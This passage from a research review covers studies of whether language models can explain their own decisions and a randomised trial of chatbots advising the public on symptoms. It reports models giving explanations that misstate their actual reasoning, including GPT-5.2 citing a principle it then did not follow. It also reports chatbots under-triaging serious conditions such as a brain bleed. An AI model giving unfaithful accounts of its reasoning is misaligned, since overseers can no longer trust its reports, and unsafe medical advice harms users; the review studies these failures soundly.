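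So the claim of an open challenge was fair for the models of 2025 and still holds for smaller open models, but it no longer holds for the best ones. Even when the researchers picked the best answer from four smaller open models on each task, the jury scored the result at only 20.3, below the 35.3 needed for an honourable mention. Five problems are too few to show how reliable the stronger models are. The obvious next step would be to run LingOly-TOO on those stronger models to see whether they still lose points under obfuscation.

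The jury also graded explanations and found that models sometimes analysed the same pattern differently from one question to the next. Gemini gave a wrong theory of how colour words work in one language but switched to the right one when asked directly, so its earlier explanations did not reflect what it could work out.

### Can a model say what would change its answer?

The lab has studied this problem more directly. Suppose a model predicts that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 is at high risk of heart disease, and a doctor asks what would have to change for it to predict low risk. The model might give a pressure of 110 as its answer. This is a counterfactual explanation, and researchers can check it by entering the altered case in a new conversation with the model.

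Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) ran this check on seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3, in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. The other authors are Yushi Yang, Bean, Chris Russell and Mahdi at Oxford, and Eoin Delaney at Trinity College Dublin. The team used three simplified prediction tasks about income, house prices and heart disease, with two to four features each. They asked each model about every possible combination of feature values (between 1,600 and 1,936 per task), so they knew exactly where its answers changed.

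An explanation is valid if the proposed change really does flip the model's answer. It is minimal if no smaller change would have done so. For a case z, a proposed alternative z′ and the nearest alternative z* that flips the answer, the excess distance is

ED = d(z, z′) − d(z, z*)

The distance d runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the distance between opposite extremes of the dataset. An excess of 0 means the model found the smallest change that works.

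When the researchers simply asked for a counterfactual, the answers were usually valid but far from minimal. o3's were always valid, but overshot by 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. When asked how a house would have to change to be worth more than $1.5 million, o3 responded 46% of the time with the largest house in the dataset, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, which is correct but not very helpful.

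When the researchers asked for the smallest change instead, the models usually changed too little. Average validity on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. The valid answers were now close to minimal, with o3 overshooting by 0.02 or less. Across all models and tasks, though, only 14.9% of answers were exactly right. Changing too little is the more worrying failure, because a doctor could take the wrong threshold seriously.

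The researchers ruled out some simple explanations. o3 made no mistakes when comparing distances, so arithmetic wasn't its problem. 91.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's invalid answers stayed invalid across 50 rewordings of the prediction question, so unstable answers weren't the main cause either. In 30 reasoning traces, a DeepSeek model never explicitly tried to predict its own response, but telling it to do so raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

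The test is demanding, and a human expert might also struggle to name the exact blood pressure at which their judgement would change. Software could avoid the problem by running the model on many altered cases and reporting the nearest one that changes the answer.

### Do explanations help predict behaviour?

An explanation may still be useful if it identifies the right factors but misses the exact threshold. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Mahdi is again a co-author, with researchers from Berkeley and Google DeepMind. A model answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether an employee will leave a company, and explains its answer. Five other models then predict its answer to a similar case, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the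 explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the explanation has removed a third of the errors. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the models' explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors.

The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in every family, which the researchers take as evidence of self-knowledge, but the advantage was small, at 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the figure was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from any sensible explanation of the answer, and only a little from the model's access to its own workings.

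Between about 6% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and gave a principle of not intervening as its reason. With the men and women swapped, it swerved into the men. Explanations were least useful on such dilemmas, where they removed only 6% of the predictors' errors on average. The tests cover only cases where the models had no obvious reason to hide their reasoning.

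The two studies are compatible, since a rough account of which factors matter can improve predictions without locating the point where an answer changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), a later paper from outside the lab, found that each doubling of model size raised the share of valid counterfactuals by 12 percentage points, while the edits stayed close to the original text. The lab had found no clear relationship between general ability and performance on this task. But the newer study measured how close the edits were to the original input, not to the smallest edit that would change the answer, so it doesn't show that larger models have solved the lab's version of the problem.

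Mayne, Kearns and their co-authors had left open whether models are fundamentally unable to predict their own behaviour, and suggested that ordinary training does not reward this skill. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models on the results of experiments that changed parts of a prompt. Two trained models became substantially better at predicting whether removing a hint would change their own answers, even though they had not been trained on hints. Training therefore seems able to correct at least some of the weakness.

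## A randomised trial of chatbots as medical advisers to the public

In the puzzle and self-explanation studies, researchers wrote the questions and scored the models' answers. Someone who asks a chatbot about a pain has to decide what to mention, and then what to do about the reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these decisions matter by giving 1,298 adults in the UK invented medical problems. Using an LLM did not help them work out what was wrong or what care to seek.

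*CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for medical chatbots, cites a poll in which 32% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

### How the trial worked

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, on conditions from the common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). They revised each one until they agreed on the right disposition, meaning the level of care to seek. The options were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, accident and emergency, and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might involve. An answer counted as right if it named at least one condition from their combined list for that scenario.

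The scenarios described the patient's symptoms, lifestyle and medical history, including details unrelated to the problem. Participants had to judge what was relevant, as a real patient would.

The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups each used a different LLM: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, and the team collected 600 responses per group between August and October 2024. The team had registered the design and analysis plan in advance, but added the experiments on LLMs without human users later to help explain the results.

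### What people got right

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chooses the right disposition | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

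On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right disposition in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition much less often. They also did worse than the control group, whose odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher. If a third of the LLM users named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

Dispositions did not differ significantly between the LLM groups and the control group. Overall, 43.0% of the choices were right, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing. People in every group tended to underestimate how serious the problem was, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

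For dispositions, the models themselves were a large part of the problem. Even when given the full scenario, they were wrong nearly half the time, and Llama 3 alone was not significantly better than the people using it. Danielle Bitterman, who studies how patients use AI at Mass General Brigham, gives a likely reason in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article. She says models learn from textbooks and case reports, and get much less exposure to the judgement calls that doctors learn from experience.

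The drop from 94.9% to under 34.5% is the trial's most quoted result, but it probably overstates the loss a little. The scoring didn't penalise wrong guesses, so it favoured long lists. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model asked for every relevant condition may well name more. The comparison with the control group is more reliable, because both groups were people answering the same questions.

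On a web page about the study, Bean and colleagues write that "chatbots still make terrible doctors" and that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. The trial supports this for working out what is wrong, but it found no difference in how well people decided where to go for care.

### Where the right answers got lost

GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when it had the full scenario, but only 65.7% of the time in conversation with users. This drop of 29 percentage points came from what users told the model and how it responded. Fewer than 34.5% of its users' final answers included a relevant condition, so the rate fell by at least another 31 points between the model's replies and the users' answers.

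Users had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

To see what was going wrong, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of those users added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. In one conversation that The Star describes, a user reported severe stomach pains lasting an hour, and the model suggested indigestion. The user hadn't mentioned where the pain was or how often it came, details that would probably have pointed to gallstones.

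The models made mistakes of their own. In two conversations, the model started with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones when the user gave more detail. In two others, it focused on a minor term in the user's message, in one case "Saudi Arabia", and wrote about that. One model recommended to someone in Britain both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

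People also used the chatbot in different ways. Several asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to suggest anything else. One trusted the answer because "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another seems to have deliberately withheld information to check the model's suggestions against it later. Some noticed errors and steered the conversation away from them.

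In one example, two people given the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage, told GPT-4o about a bad headache, a stiff neck and trouble with light. It told the first to rest in a dark room and take painkillers, and the second to go to the emergency room. Bean and colleagues describe the messages as very similar, but only the second user said that the headache had come on "suddenly" and was the "worst" ever. Sudden onset is a classic warning sign of this kind of bleed, so the model was right to act on this. Its advice to the first user was still dangerous, because a terrible headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light needs urgent attention anyway, and it could have asked how the headache began.

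Bean made a similar point to the newspaper, saying that users shouldn't have to come up with the perfect question and that chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors do. The article also exaggerates in reporting that about half the mistakes came from user error. The figure seems to come from the 16 incomplete first messages in a sample of only 30, but incomplete first messages are normal in medicine, and doctors expect them and ask for the rest.

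### Why the usual tests missed the problem

Developers commonly test models' medical knowledge with MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues gave the same three models the 236 MedQA questions that involved conditions from their scenarios. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people. A model's exam score on a topic was largely uncorrelated with how well people did when they used it on the matching scenario. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

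An exam question supplies the relevant facts and a short list of answers, so it skips both steps at which the trial's participants lost information. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the trial to argue that evaluation should start before anyone has turned a patient's worry into a well-described case. Doctors do this by taking a history. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors could reach the eventual diagnosis for 66 from the referral letter and the history alone.

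The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the gap itself. Some topics had very few exam questions (six for tinnitus and ten for subarachnoid haemorrhage), and the noise in such scores can hide a real relationship. The trial also tested only three models, too few to show whether models that do better on exams tend to help their users more, which a hospital choosing between two models would want to know.

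A more realistic option is to have another LLM play the patient. The researchers repeated the trial with simulated users. They instructed GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, describe the symptoms in everyday language and consult one of the three models. They ran ten conversations for each combination of scenario and model, 300 in total.

The simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did but well below the models alone, so the simulation reproduced some of the accuracy lost when real people used the models. They chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time, about as often as the models alone, so the simulation reproduced none of the loss on that measure.

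The simulated users' choices also varied much less than real people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right disposition or none did. Real people given the same scenario and model disagreed with each other.

The researchers then checked whether scenarios that were hard for simulated users were also hard for real ones. They fitted a line predicting real users' scores from simulated users' scores. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated users score ten points higher on a scenario, real users do too, and a slope of 0 would mean no relationship. For dispositions, the slopes were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+, and only the first was clearly above zero. All-or-nothing scores tend to flatten such a line, so these figures may understate the link. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01,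 so the simulation did not help predict which cases people would find difficult.

A later paper, *The Average Patient* (2026), found the same lack of variety in simulated psychiatric patients. It compared them with real people who had the same total scores on a nine-item questionnaire. With a one-line instruction, GPT-4o-mini's answers had a diversity score of 2.23, against 8.09 for the real respondents. Showing it five real answer sheets raised the score to 4.51. With better prompts, simulated users could become more useful for finding obvious faults cheaply, but they don't yet look like a replacement for people.

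### Limits and criticism

The participants were paid £2.25 to take part and read about symptoms they didn't have. Ethan Goh, who leads a network at Stanford that evaluates AI in medicine, told the New York Times that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. Real patients could do better, because they can feel where the pain is and have a strong reason to keep asking, or worse, because they may be frightened or in a hurry. Bean and colleagues chose written scenarios to avoid putting anyone at risk, and acknowledge that their design leaves out stress and urgency.

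These problems affected the control group too, so they don't easily explain why it did better. But the trial can't rule out that low effort does more harm in a chat than in a search, which could explain the difference. A chatbot will give a tidy answer to a vague one-line question, while a page of search results at least shows several possibilities.

All ten conditions were fairly common and were chosen so that a writer could describe the symptoms without technical terms. Search engines and general knowledge probably work best on conditions like these, and the researchers say that results might differ for rare diseases. Uneven dropout doesn't seem to be a problem, since the 101 people who started the main task but didn't finish it were spread about evenly across the groups.

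The age of the models is a more serious limitation. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company had retired the model in the trial, and that its current models were significantly better at health questions and about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. These are the company's own figures. They are relevant to the loss during the conversation, since a model that asks more questions should get more of the facts, but less relevant to whether people recognise the right answer. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but think it unclear whether people using them would do any better.

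### Later trials and real patients

Most research on chatbots for symptoms doesn't measure people's decisions. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found ten studies on symptoms and self-care, which relied mainly on people's own accounts of using chatbots and their opinions of them.

In a trial published before the Oxford study, *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) had members of the public choose a level of care before and after using either a symptom-checker app or an LLM. A good app raised the share of correct decisions from 53.2% to 64.5%, while the LLM left it unchanged at about 55%. So the lack of benefit for dispositions isn't peculiar to the Oxford scenarios, but it isn't inevitable either, because the app helped. Symptom checkers typically lead the user through a series of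 questions, which may partly explain the app's advantage.

A much larger Google study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), supports the idea that the questions matter. It randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with real symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before settling on a diagnosis, using either the standard questions that doctors learn or questions the model chose itself. Accuracy was 28% higher on average with the interviews. The right diagnosis was among the chatbot's top five suggestions in about 78% of cases with the standard questions and 72% with the model's own.

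The researchers checked the diagnoses against what participants said a clinician had told them, but only 1,228 participants reported this. In a subset of 517 cases, the chatbot's list of diagnoses was more accurate than lists by doctors who read the same conversation. Those doctors couldn't ask their own questions, so this isn't a full comparison with a medical consultation.

Breda and colleagues present their study as a response to the Oxford trial, but they misread its main number. They say the AI's accuracy fell to 34.5% when members of the public relayed the symptoms, and they attribute most of the fall to the incomplete information people gave. The 34.5% refers to people's final answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, which is not far below the SymptomAI figures, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison. SymptomAI addresses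 the information lost when patients describe their symptoms to the model, but it scored only the chatbot's list of diagnoses and did not measure what users concluded from it.

The same is true of a study in a Boston clinic. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 patients talk to AMIE, another Google system based on Gemini, shortly before an urgent care appointment. A doctor watched every conversation and never had to stop one. For the 98 patients who attended their appointments, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis 90% of the time, and its first suggestion was right 56% of the time.

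This is good evidence that a recent model can take a useful history from real patients. But the study had no control group, and clinic staff had already ruled out anyone who needed emergency care, so the hardest decisions about what level of care patients needed had been made. The supervising doctor also spoke to each patient afterwards and corrected any errors, whereas someone using a chatbot alone at home has neither the screening nor the doctor.

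Disposition still looks like a weak point in newer products. *CARE-Bench* reports a 2026 study in which Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, on written cases. The tool recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. According to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, the tool's advice on borderline cases also shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the case mentioned family or friends playing down the symptoms. The test involved no human users, so user interaction did not contribute to these errors.

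The closest thing to a repeat of the Oxford trial took place in China. In *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, researchers assigned 6,360 people to DeepSeek or a search engine and gave each person one of 48 cases. Participants answered before and after using the tool, so the researchers can measure how much each person improved. The researchers also tested 33 doctors on the same cases. AI Analytics lists the trial as finished in July 2025, but the registry entry contains no results.

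The exclusion rule could favour the LLM. The researchers excluded people who finished in under six minutes in the DeepSeek group, but under three in the search group. If careless participants tend to be fast, this removes more of them from the DeepSeek group. There may be a good reason for the difference, such as chats taking longer, but the results would be more convincing with an analysis that includes everyone.

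Newer systems that interview patients have probably narrowed the gap between a model's knowledge and its answers in conversation. It is still unclear whether people using them now make better decisions than people using a search engine.

### What Mahdi wants developers and regulators to do

Mahdi told Science News that "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it". That fits the results for naming conditions better than those for dispositions, where the models also did poorly on their own. In the University of Oxford's announcement, Mahdi argued that AI systems need rigorous testing with diverse, real users before anyone relies on them in healthcare, just as regulators require clinical trials for new drugs.

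The paper makes a slightly milder recommendation, that developers, policymakers and regulators consider testing with human users as a foundation for evaluating these systems before deployment. It also suggests starting with written scenarios and moving to more realistic conditions only once a model does well on those. Exam scores and simulated patients could still be useful for early checks, but they wouldn't be enough to show that a product is safe for the public.

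A company that can afford to train a model can afford to run a trial like this before releasing it. Paying the 1,298 participants £2.25 each came to about £2,900. The trial would have to be quick, because companies replace their models every few months, whereas a drug stays the same after approval. The Oxford results appeared about 16 months after the last participant finished, by which time OpenAI had retired the model, but collecting the data took less than eight weeks.
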